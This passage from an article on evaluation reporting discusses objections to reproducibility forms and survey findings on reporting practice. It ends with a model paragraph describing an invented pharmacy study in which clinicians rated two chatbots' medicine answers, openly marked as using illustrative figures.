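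Belz and Thomson accept that forms take time to fill in, especially a team's first, but say that the work gets much quicker with practice and that the benefits far outweigh the time spent. They don't report how long a form takes. They recommend completing it before the study, which is the best way to make the time worthwhile. A pharmacy that has to write down how it will train its raters is more likely to notice that it has no plan for this. After the study, it only has to update the answers that changed.

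Another objection is that the forms may go unchecked. Mei and colleagues say that conferences already require checklists, but reviewers rarely check whether the answers are accurate or complete. Belz and colleagues likewise find that, despite these checklists, authors release too little for others to repeat their work. A completed form is more useful if the authors also publish the rating guide, the rated answers and each rater's original scores, because readers can then check the main claims. Journals could also audit a small random sample of forms, which would give all authors a reason to be accurate.

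Attitudes may be improving faster than practice. *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (Thomson, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 149 researchers in 2022 and 149 in 2024, and found that views were moving towards better practice. But Mei and colleagues, who used a language model to check 1,891 papers from 2023 to 2025, found that authors reported the details about as often at the end of the period as at the beginning.

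### A model paragraph

A full report doesn't need much space. With invented figures where earlier examples gave none, the pharmacy could describe its study like this:

> The pharmacy put forty patients' questions about medicines to two chatbots in March 2026 (versions and prompts in the appendix). It drew thirty questions at random from its phone records and added ten about drug interactions. It did no power analysis. A family doctor, a hospital doctor and a pharmacist, who had no part in building or choosing the chatbots, scored all eighty answers for accuracy (1 to 5) and completeness (1 to 4). They could also choose "cannot judge", but never did. For the ten interaction questions, they also filled in yes/no checklists. Before scoring, they had two hours of training and two practice rounds of ten answers, and the pharmacy revised the rating guide between the rounds. They worked separately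 in supervised sessions without AI tools. Each saw the answers in a different random order, without the chatbots' names. Before any discussion, the ICC for accuracy was 0.62 for the first chatbot (95% interval 0.46 to 0.75) and 0.48 for the second (0.30 to 0.65; single rater, two-way random effects, absolute agreement). The clinicians discussed every answer that any of them had scored 3 or lower for accuracy and agreed on a final score. The other answers got the median of the three scores. The first chatbot had 28, 6, 2, 0 and 4 answers with final accuracy scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 (mean 4.35), and the second had 14, 22, 4, 0 and 0 (mean 4.25). The difference in means was 0.10 (95% interval −0.35 to 0.55). The first chatbot got the worst score on 10% of its answers (3% to 24%) and the second on none (0% to 9%). In a separate test with ten planted errors, each clinician caught between seven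 and nine. All three clinicians work at one hospital, and the questions include more drug interactions than patients usually ask about. The rating guide, checklists, answers, individual scores and completeness results are online.
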